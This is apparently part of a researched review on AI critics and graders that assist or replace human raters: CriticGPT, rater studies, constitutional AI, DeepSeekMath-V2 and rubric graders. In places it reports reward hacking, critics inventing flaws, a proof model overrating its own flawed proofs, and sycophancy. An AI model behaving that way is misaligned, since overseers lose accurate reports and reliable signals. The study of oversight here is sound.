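*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a stricter scheme for code, in which the tampering is automated. A program changed correct solutions to programming exercises in one place at a time and kept the 7,358 versions that failed a hidden test. Half of the programs in training were buggy, and the rest were correct. To report a bug, the model had to give an input on which the program under review behaved differently from the correct solution. It earned a reward r if the input worked, 0.3 for calling a program correct, whether or not it was, and nothing for a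 false alarm. Reporting a bug therefore has the higher expected reward only if r times the chance of being right exceeds 0.3, so raising r makes weaker suspicions worth reporting. A computer runs every reported input, so catching false alarms doesn't depend on a human rater's attention.

But this needs a correct solution to compare against. McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would also work on long, open-ended tasks where no such solution exists, so they kept people involved.

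### Force Sampling Beam Search

CriticGPT's training favoured precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, over recall, the share of real flaws that are reported. After PPO, it raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT but could also miss more real flaws. Longer critiques catch more bugs because each extra comment is another chance to find a real problem, but it is also another chance to nitpick or invent one.

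McAleese and colleagues corrected for this with a procedure that they named Force Sampling Beam Search. Beam search is a standard way of generating text that keeps the few best unfinished versions and extends each of them. "Force" refers to making the critic quote another passage when it might otherwise stop. It works like this:

1. The system starts the critique with the mark that opens a quotation, so the critic has to quote some part of the answer and then comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
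2. The reward model scores the four, and the system keeps the best two.
3. The system removes the signal that ended each of the two, along with any last paragraph that contains no quotation, and adds another opening mark. The critic writes four continuations of each, making eight new critiques.
4. The system keeps the best two again and repeats step 3 until it has completed four rounds.
5. The system ranks the critiques from all the rounds by their reward score plus a bonus for each quoted passage, and returns the top one.

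The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. The formula in the last step is

final score = reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose the search has produced three candidates. A quotes two passages and has a reward score of 3.0, B quotes four and has 2.6, and C quotes six and has 1.4. With these invented numbers, the choice depends on the bonus:

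| Bonus per passage | A (2 passages) | B (4 passages) | C (6 passages) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | A |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | B |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | C |

A small bonus favours precision by selecting a short critique that the reward model scores highly, while a large bonus favours recall by selecting a long critique whose later comments are less reliable. Because the bonus is applied only in the last step, OpenAI can change this balance without retraining, and could even re-rank the same 28 critiques. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four or five quoted passages, and used the setting with four for most of their results.

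CriticGPT's full critique of the "/safedir" answer shows what the extra comments can be like. Besides the comment about the insecure path test, it included an objection that the function opened files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing, and a warning that the function's error messages could reveal internal details. It ended with a statement that all these issues had to be fixed. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstated the severity of the lesser issues. A smaller bonus might have produced a critique with only the comment about the path test, which is the one a rater most needs.

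Forced quoting also means that the critic can't reply that the code is fine. The 2022 critic had to critique every answer too, even a perfect one. Saunders and colleagues dealt with this by having the model separately estimate whether the answer had any flaws, which they could use to decide whether to ask for a critique.

The search cannot replace the training. When McAleese and colleagues applied it to ChatGPT, using the same reward model to choose among the results, ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. Choosing the best of 28 critiques helps less if most of them contain a false alarm.

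Nobody knows which bonus is best for training ChatGPT. To find out, OpenAI would have to collect separate ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. The best setting also depends on who reads the critiques, since a paid rater can spend time checking doubtful comments that a busy programmer would resent. Trębacz, who devised the search, called the number of issues to report "the most basic knob" of a code reviewer. OpenAI's later reviewer still has that control, but developers now adjust it by giving the model written instructions, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

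## Do critiques make human raters better?

Critiques help people find more flaws in an answer. OpenAI's researchers showed this for summaries in 2022 and for code in 2024. But raters have to give a verdict, and finding more flaws doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. Experiments that measured verdicts have had mixed results, and AI help of any kind has done little for raters who were already good at the task.

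### Summaries in 2022

The oldest experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because the critic that Saunders and colleagues trained wrote less helpful critiques than people did. Each rater received a passage of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, a question about one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story, and a summary that answered the question. The rater had to list as many different flaws in the summary as possible, reading only as much of the passage as necessary. In half the cases, the rater also saw up to eight critiques by the model, sorted by the model's predictions of their helpfulness. The rater could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

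The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others in good faith. The same people also wrote misleading summaries, each with a flaw they tried to hide.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which the rater found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of the raters' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
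| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. Most of these flaws came directly from the model's critiques, and raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. The extra flaws were mostly minor, typically something the summary had left out, but raters also found more of the serious ones.

A rater who can adopt a critique with one click may accept bad ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had the people who wrote the misleading summaries judge whether the other raters' critiques were valid. The valid share barely changed when raters had help from the model, so the critiques they took from it were about as reliable as their own. But raters with help wrote more critiques, so they also wrote more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23 by these figures.

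Ratings also fell, from 5.6 to 4.9, but there was no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so it's unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task in which raters compared answers, but found it harder to work with and switched to counting flaws.

### CriticGPT and the contractors

Two years later, the model wrote better critiques than the humans did. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT to review code, either alone or starting from a critique by CriticGPT. The contractors could run the code, look things up, and delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted some of CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. Other contractors then compared critiques of the same answer, four at a time, without knowing where each came from.

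Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. The models also caught many more of the bugs. Ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors, so the advantage did not depend entirely on CriticGPT's training. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and found that the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. These were GPT-4 models, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the gap now.

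On ChatGPT's natural bugs, the models' lead was smaller. Here a figure of 63% appears in two places with two different meanings. In the paper's abstract, it is how often contractors preferred a model's critique to a human one. In OpenAI's announcement, it is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critique to ChatGPT's. Both are correct, because the two results happen to be almost identical, as an appendix to the paper shows:

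| Comparison on natural bugs | First one preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unassisted contractor | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against an unassisted contractor | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8% |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval. The 95% interval for contractors with CriticGPT would run from roughly 56% to 65%, still clearly above an even split.

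The announcement describes that last result as people with CriticGPT outperforming people without it 60% of the time, but the experiment measured which critique a second contractor preferred. By that measure, people with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone, since the difference between 60.4% and 62.8% is well within chance.

CriticGPT found the bugs, and the contractors working with it removed some of its bad comments. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms and nitpicks, though still more than contractors produced alone. CriticGPT alone did not achieve this combination at any of the search settings McAleese and colleagues tried.

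CriticGPT's training also made up for a large difference in scale, at least on planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training (the initial training on raw text, which uses most of the computing power) to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did. They call this a naive extrapolation, and planted bugs were the kind CriticGPT had seen most in training. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without its search procedure could miss more than ChatGPT. In a fairer comparison on natural bugs, with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall.

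The experiment in which critiques exposed serious problems in "flawless" answers also tested whether CriticGPT's critiques are useful in other subjects. CriticGPT had learned to critique only code, but most of the tasks didn't involve code. McAleese and colleagues also found that the reward model's scores could help decide which answers people should look at again. Answers whose critiques scored highly were more likely to contain a real problem, and those critiques contained fewer false alarms.

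These results come from conditions that suit a critic, because the programs were short and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines. OpenAI also warned that even an expert with a critic's help may be unable to judge some very complex answers.

The contractors were a representative sample of the people who rate ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues thought it "surely possible" to find people who could beat the models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) suggests how the best people might differ from these contractors. In that study, 45 expert scientists judged criticisms from reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. The top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, 6 to 10 percentage points more often than those of three AI reviewers. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues, and they did at least as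 well as the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure. So a critic can contribute important points even when the human reviewers are strong, but someone has to check them.

### Choosing the right answer

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment, reported only in an appendix, in which each verdict was either right or wrong. They took hard problems from programming contests and collected pairs of ChatGPT's solutions in which one passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to say which was which, without running the code. Some of them also saw a critique of each solution, but the critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy.

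The researchers suspect an imbalance in computing power. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so they had to generate many attempts to get one that passed. The critic, an early version without CriticGPT's search procedure, got a single try at finding the bug in the failed attempt and usually missed it. A stronger critic might well have helped, but the result shows that the gains on the other tasks don't automatically carry over to choosing the better answer, which is what raters do when they produce training data.

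A small experiment on exam questions found some benefit from critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues gave 32 Chinese graduates, most of them full-time annotators, multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English that were too hard for most of them. People answered some questions alone, some after seeing two answers by an AI model, and some after seeing two answers and two critiques, each of which compared the answers and gave a verdict on which option was right. The table shows the share of questions that people got right, with a smaller and a larger version of the model, Qwen2.5.

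| Test and model | Alone | With AI answers | With AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

The researchers see this as evidence that critiques let people supervise a model that outperforms them. But most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Judging by the percentages, each cell had 64 questions, so the effect of adding critiques ranged from two fewer correct answers to five more. Critiques may have helped a little, but the sample is too small to be sure.

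### Developers who start from an AI review

Contractors using CriticGPT often kept the critic's comments and seldom added their own. This can do harm only if the critic misses problems, because a person who starts from its list might stop looking for others.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this with 29 developers who averaged eleven years of programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java or Python programs in which the researchers had planted problems. Each developer was assigned one review to do alone, one to start from a review written by GPT-4, and one to start from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this last review themselves but told the developers that an AI had written it.

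Developers who were given GPT-4's code review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not report a larger number of serious ones. They mostly looked at the places GPT-4 had flagged, whereas developers working alone commented on many parts of the code. Neither GPT-4's review nor a perfect review saved time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

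*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls AI reviews "counterproductive", but this experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. Developers given an AI review did not find more of the serious problems, but the main findings don't show that they found fewer either. With only 72 reviews, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Most of the planted problems, such as duplicated code, made the code harder to maintain but did not make it give wrong results. GPT-4 also had no training as a critic and was given a one-line request for a detailed review. The narrowing of attention is more worrying because it also appeared when the starting review was perfect.

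AI help can save time on other tasks, such as evaluating machine translation, where people mark each error in the text and then score the translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a model marked likely errors in advance and was set to mark too many so that it would miss few. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, the quality of the evaluations stayed the same, and people showed little tendency to defer to the model. AI comments on code may save less time, because checking one can require tracing what the whole program does, while someone who knows both languages can check a marked phrase by reading it.

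### Raters who are already good

The most detailed study of AI help for raters is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which online workers judged whether individual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone.

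Jain and colleagues reasoned that a developer could accept the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and leave the rest to people, so they concentrated on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, which was worse than the raters. The researchers then divided raters from the same pool, including some who had taken part before, into ten groups. One group worked without the AI's output, and the others each saw a different selection of it.

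Raters working alone were right 67.3% of the time. Only the group that saw the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or conclusions, did significantly better, at 73.3%. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong.

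CriticGPT's comments fall between these two kinds of help. Each one quotes a line the rater can check, as the evidence did, but also labels that line wrong, as a verdict would. The researchers did not test anything quite like this, because their fact-checker could also mark a sentence as correct.

Jain and colleagues later ran a third round with the same pool of workers, who had by then practised on this task and similar ones. Unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped significantly. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, did worse than unaided raters, at 70.0%.

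These workers were practised but not expert, and the AI was advising them on the sentences it was least able to judge. Over all 1,918 sentences, most of which the AI got right, raters with help still did better than raters without it, but the AI alone did better than both. Adding a person to the AI is therefore useful only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the AI finds things the rater would miss and the rater can tell when the AI is mistaken. CriticGPT's contractors seem to have been in that range, because they missed many bugs that the critic found but could reject some of its bad comments.

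Paying for accuracy also made the benefit smaller. In a separate test, raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, unaided raters got 68.9% of the difficult sentences right and raters with evidence got 72.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus also did not make raters any less likely to follow the AI's wrong verdicts.

Real experts have this problem too. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of the output of an AI judge that scores teaching videos, then had experts check it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Catching an error improves the training data only if the expert then changes their own rating, which seldom happened. The experts revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's output contained a planted error and 17% where it did not.

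### When the AI is wrong

Average accuracy can hide whether human raters catch the AI's mistakes, which is what matters most about them. If AI help improves ratings only where the AI was right, a developer could get the same improvement for less money by using the AI's verdicts instead.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this. The study used several kinds of questions, from reading comprehension to spotting deception, and offered people help on the ones where a model was least sure of its answer. People who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, were right 38.3% of the time, up from 28.4% without help. The model alone scored 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestion was correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

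A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), found that AI help could make raters' judgments worse. In the study, 416 people judged 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was being deceptive. The verdict on each item was the majority view of three raters. One form of help showed raters three possible answers with reasons, in random order so that they couldn't tell which one the model favoured. The other split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers that the model was confident about.

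| | No help | Three possible answers | No help | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used for comparison | Claude Sonnet | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | Gemini |
| People's accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People's accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. People corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes, but their accuracy on items the model got right rose by 7.3 points with the first form of help and 11.5 with the second. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first form and 84.9% with the second.

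Showing raters the correct answer did not ensure that they chose it. On one set of questions about deception, when the model's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was correct, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the correct one. The explanations for the wrong answers may have been more convincing, or the items may just have been hard. Shi and colleagues also warn that their comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the help caused the drop.

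Neither form of help was a critique. A list of possible answers invites the rater to pick one, while a critique argues against an existing answer, so it may well make raters more suspicious rather than more trusting. In 2022, raters who saw critiques did give lower ratings. The danger is that raters will take a lack of criticism as a sign that there is no bug. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model, so they may miss the same bugs. If developers concentrate on the lines that an AI has flagged, raters could do the same. They would then be less likely to catch a bug that both models miss than if they had worked without a critique. No experiment has measured how often this happens to ChatGPT's raters.

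### From better ratings to a better model

The purpose of helping raters is to train better models. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether CriticGPT's critiques lead to better models. Doing so would have required training one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then comparing the code the two models write. They assumed that catching more bugs would be enough to produce better models.

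The assumption is reasonable, but it could fail if critics replace scattered human errors with consistent ones. Suppose a critic flags every program that lacks elaborate error handling, even a ten-line script that doesn't need it. Raters who agree will mark such scripts down, and the reward model will learn the pattern. ChatGPT would then learn to add elaborate error handling to every short script. Careless mistakes by individual raters do less damage because they don't consistently favor one kind of answer, so a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons largely averages them out.

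AI suggestions make people's labels more alike. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. This shift also distorts any later test that relies on the labels. When the researchers used them to grade the model, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The shift is probably weaker for code, where raters can often run the program to check whether the critic is right.

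Anyone who tried to run the missing experiment would also need an independent check, such as hidden tests, because raters who use a critic would tend to favour a model trained on that critic's preferences, whether or not its code was any better. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues knew of few longer studies of critics in a working rating operation, and they wanted more that tracked both the contractors' productivity and the quality of the resulting model.

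## Have critiques entered the training of released models?

Critiques have entered the training of released models, mainly through automated graders. There is much less evidence that OpenAI has trained such models by showing critiques to its raters, which was the use it announced for CriticGPT. A critic can be used in production as an adviser to raters, an automated grader or a code reviewer sold to developers. Code reviewers are the easiest to see from outside, but their use is weak evidence about training, because a comment on a customer's code need not affect any model.

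### Critiques for raters

OpenAI was building assistants for human judges well before CriticGPT. In 2022, it called recursive reward modelling its main direction and listed the assistants it had trained. One wrote chapter summaries so that people who hadn't read a book could judge a summary of it. Another browsed the web and supplied quotes and links for checking facts. The list also included the critic built by Saunders and colleagues. OpenAI presented these assistants as research and did not say that any had helped to label data for a product.

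In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling, and that it planned to scale the work up and put it into practice. A web search found no later confirmation that it had done so, though the search did not cover news reports or public remarks by OpenAI's staff. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that the plan failed, because OpenAI has little reason to publish details of how its raters work.

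A more informative remark dates from December 2025, when Trębacz and colleagues, describing OpenAI's newer code reviewer, wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz had worked on both systems, so this is a well-informed opinion, but it is about reviewing code for developers. They explain that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks, and they list what the new reviewer adds, including reasoning, tools and access to the whole codebase. A rater judging a 400-token program needs little of this, so the remark doesn't settle whether raters ever used CriticGPT.

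The phrase "in practice" does make heavy use by raters less likely, since it would be an odd choice of words if CriticGPT had become a standard part of labelling at OpenAI. The best guess is that CriticGPT itself remained a research system. A successor may or may not be helping raters today.

### Critiques that no rater reads

Unlike a conventional reward model, which returns only a number, a generative reward model writes some text about the answer and then gives its score. Writing the text first can affect the score, because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. A grader that has just written "this step divides by a number that could be zero" is less likely to award full marks. A critique written after the score can't make that score more accurate, though it may still help a developer audit the grader.

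In either case, the training algorithm uses only the number. The answerer learns from the wording of a critique only if the developer arranges for it, for example by asking the answerer to revise its work.

Anthropic used revision in constitutional AI (2022), a method that it later used to train its Claude models. The researchers wrote a list of principles, the "constitution", and collected requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The first stage went like this:

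1. The model answers a request, for instance by explaining how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers' prompt asks the model to critique its own answer in light of one of the principles. The model might write that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the critique, and may repeat the process with another principle.
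4. The researchers train a model on the revised answers, so that it learns to give answers of that kind straight away.

In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better followed a principle. Those choices, together with human ratings of helpfulness, trained a reward model. The written critiques were therefore used to produce examples for the model to imitate, not to calculate rewards.

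Anthropic also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking models to revise their answers without critiquing them first. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but critiques made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions that followed usually improved the answers. Anthropic kept the critiques partly because they made the model's reasoning easier to see.

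In one of the earliest released models trained with critiques, the critiques may have contributed very little. This may be because a model can tell that instructions for breaking into a network are harmful without first writing a critique, whereas a gap in a long proof is much harder to notice.

### Scoring proofs by listing their flaws

Mathematical proofs provide the clearest example of critiques that lead directly to a reward. A program can check a final answer but not a proof written in ordinary language, and a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a critic for such proofs and then used it to train a model that writes them.

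The critic, called a verifier, reads a problem and a proof. It summarises any issues it finds and gives one of three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. As long as its output had the required format, the critic earned

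reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|.

A critic that gave 0.5 to a proof the experts had scored 0 would therefore earn a reward of 0.5. Because the formula depends only on the score, a critic could earn the full reward while inventing the flaws it listed, so the researchers added a second check on whether those flaws were real.

The critic's score then became the reward for the model that writes proofs. That model had its own weakness. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic could easily find errors. They therefore trained it to follow each proof with a critique of its own, and split the reward:

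reward = 0.76 × score for the proof + 0.24 × score for the self-critique.

A self-critique scores well if it predicts the critic's score and lists issues that are valid. The table shows the most the model can earn in several cases.

| Critic's score for the proof | Model's own score for it | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
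| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't fix its proof gets a reward only if it admits the proof is flawed. It gets a much larger reward for fixing the flaw before it finishes, which is the behaviour the researchers wanted.

The finished model also used critiques when solving hard problems. It wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs using some of the critiques, favoring critiques that had found a problem. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 critiques, for at most 16 rounds. Experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

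These results show that a critic can supply useful rewards for work that no program can check. They don't show how much the written list of issues contributed, because the experiments did not include a critic trained to give only a score.

People still had a role, though it differed from the one OpenAI planned for its raters. DeepSeek's experts judged proofs and critiques to train the critic, which then judged the proofs used in training. In the last two rounds of training, an automated procedure also took over labelling new proofs, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

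### Graders that follow a rubric

Unlike a proof, which is either valid or not, most requests to a chatbot have no answer that is strictly right or wrong. Developers have started to give automated graders written criteria, or rubrics, for judging these answers.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, did this in 2025 for Kimi K2, a model with downloadable weights. It used what it called a self-critique reward for tasks such as creative writing. Kimi K2 wrote several answers to a request, then acted as the critic and ranked them by comparing pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics covered clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Others blocked easy ways of winning over a grader by barring answers from opening with praise for the question or explaining why they were good. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

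A model that grades its own work could reinforce its own biases. Moonshot tried to prevent this by continuing to train the critic on tasks where a program could check the result, such as mathematics. It expected that a critic that stayed accurate on those tasks would also judge essays better. This is plausible, but accuracy in mathematics doesn't guarantee good judgement of essays. Moonshot also acknowledged that the rubrics, which discourage disclaimers and reward clear, single answers, may favour confident answers even when a question calls for a hesitant one.

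The self-critique reward is a ranking of answers, and Moonshot's description doesn't require the critic to identify a specific flaw. Moonshot also trained a less prominent grader to check each sentence of an answer for factual claims that the supplied material doesn't support, and used it as a reward model in the same training. This grader is closer to CriticGPT because it at least locates the problem, much as CriticGPT does when it quotes a line.

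For Kimi K2.5 in 2026, Moonshot extended generative reward models to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents and other files. The reward models scored qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail, in addition to the checks that a program could make. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics so that the model would be less likely to learn to score well on only one of them.

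DeepSeek has moved further from human ratings in its general-purpose models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative reward model guided by rubrics for tasks that are hard to check. The model being trained acts as its own reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek reports that this required only a small set of human annotations.

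The rewards reached the final model indirectly. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them, so a habit that a grader encouraged in a specialist could still end up in the released model. As with Kimi K2, calling the grader a "critic" claims more than the published description supports. The grader reasons before it scores, and that reasoning may well include a list of flaws, but DeepSeek doesn't say that it has to.

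OpenAI has published less about its graders. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains how OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. OpenAI scored each of the model's responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. In describing this step, OpenAI doesn't say what produced the scores or whether any explanation came with them.

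The same card gives a fuller account of a fact-checking grader, which has web access and identifies major and minor errors in the model's answers. People who independently checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the grader usually seemed to have caught more errors than the people had. A grader like this could supply rewards, but the card describes using it only to measure how often GPT-5 makes things up.

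Before GPT-5 came out, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was relying increasingly on reinforcement learning with a "universal verifier" that automatically rates a model's output. Press accounts describe the verifier as a language model that researches an answer in various sources and then grades it, which would make it similar to the fact-checking grader. The technical details are unclear, and the reports don't establish that it writes critiques.

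### A checker for training and a reviewer for people

OpenAI confirms that it uses automated checks to train models that write code. Trębacz and colleagues mention these checks to explain why the company trains its code reviewer separately. Checking code during training and reviewing code both involve finding mistakes, but a system suited to one can be bad at the other.

For the reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues weigh the value of a comment like this:

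value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real bug would take up 20 minutes of a developer's time later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another 10 minutes by distracting the developer and eroding trust. A comment that is 60% likely to be right then has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 20 − 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 3 minutes. At 40%, the expected benefit is 0.4 × 20 − 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −3 minutes, so the reviewer should not make the comment.

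During training, no developer has to spend time checking the comment. A false alarm lowers the reward for one good answer among many, and no annoyed customer switches the system off, so it makes sense to act on much weaker suspicions. Trębacz and colleagues accept that checkers used in training will be over-sensitive, because the aim there is to catch as many potential mistakes as possible.

The checker can also have information that a reviewer lacks. In the "/safedir" task, a training-time checker's instructions could include the requirement that the function withstand symbolic links, so it could mark code that ignores them as wrong. A reviewer working for a developer has to infer what the developer wants from incomplete specifications and the conventions of the surrounding code. The same function might be in a script that only its author will run, where a warning about attackers would be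 a nuisance.

Even in training, a reviewer can be too sensitive. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to please a checker may become overly cautious or adopt a style that frustrates users. They therefore treat the reviewer as a separate training task and monitor how well it grades the output of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A code reviewer that developers like may therefore raise too few objections to be a good grader, since a good grader may raise more doubtful objections than anyone would want from a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also don't say whether the checks used in training produce written critiques or only scores.

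Some released models have also been trained to write or judge critiques, whether or not their own critiques ever supplied a reward. OpenAI trained its code reviewer as part of released Codex models, and the same underlying model both writes code and reviews it. DeepSeek likewise trained its models to judge as well as to answer.

### Debate in released models

A search of research papers on training by debate found experiments but no released model trained this way. The search did not cover system cards, company blogs or news reports, so a developer may have announced such a model elsewhere. A developer may also use debate without disclosing it.

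*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this. It groups debate with self-play and finds that developers mainly use self-play to generate synthetic data for training weaker models "rather than as a live alignment protocol".

The experiments suggest that developers could train a model by debate if they thought it worthwhile. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which resembles RLHF but uses a model in place of the raters. With debate, the answerer's accuracy on questions held out of training peaked about 2 percentage points higher, a modest gain that closed roughly 45% of the gap to a model trained on rewards from reliable checks of the answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on instead of declining, which the researchers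 consider more important than the higher peak.

Among the released models described here, DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to debate, because one process criticises a proof and another checks the criticism. But the critic's reward is highest when its score matches the correct one, so it is rewarded as much for passing a good proof as for failing a bad one. The model that wrote the proof also cannot reply to the criticism before the verdict, although it can revise the proof afterwards.

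### The evidence for each route

The table treats debate separately, for comparison.

| Route | Developer | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques shown to raters | OpenAI, with CriticGPT | OpenAI announced the start of integration in 2024. The search found no later confirmation, and Trębacz and colleagues called CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment. | Weak |
| Automated critique followed by revision | Anthropic, with constitutional AI | Anthropic described the method and used it to train Claude. Large models revised about as well without writing critiques. | Strong for use, weak for benefit |
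| Automated critique followed by a score | DeepSeek, with DeepSeekMath-V2 | Shao and colleagues describe a critic that lists issues and then gives the score used as a reward. | Strong |
| Automated grading by rubric | Moonshot, with Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Moonshot described graders that rank or score answers, without requiring them to list flaws. | Strong for graders, weak for written critiques |
| Automated grading by rubric | DeepSeek, with DeepSeek-V4 | *DeepSeek-V4* describes a grader that reasons before scoring and helps train the specialist models. | Strong for graders, moderate for written critiques |
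| Automated scores and checks | OpenAI, with GPT-5 and its coding models | OpenAI used sycophancy scores as rewards, and Trębacz and colleagues mention automated checks on code. | Strong for automated checks on code, weak for written critiques |
| "Universal verifier" | OpenAI | The Decoder and other outlets reported on it. | Weak |
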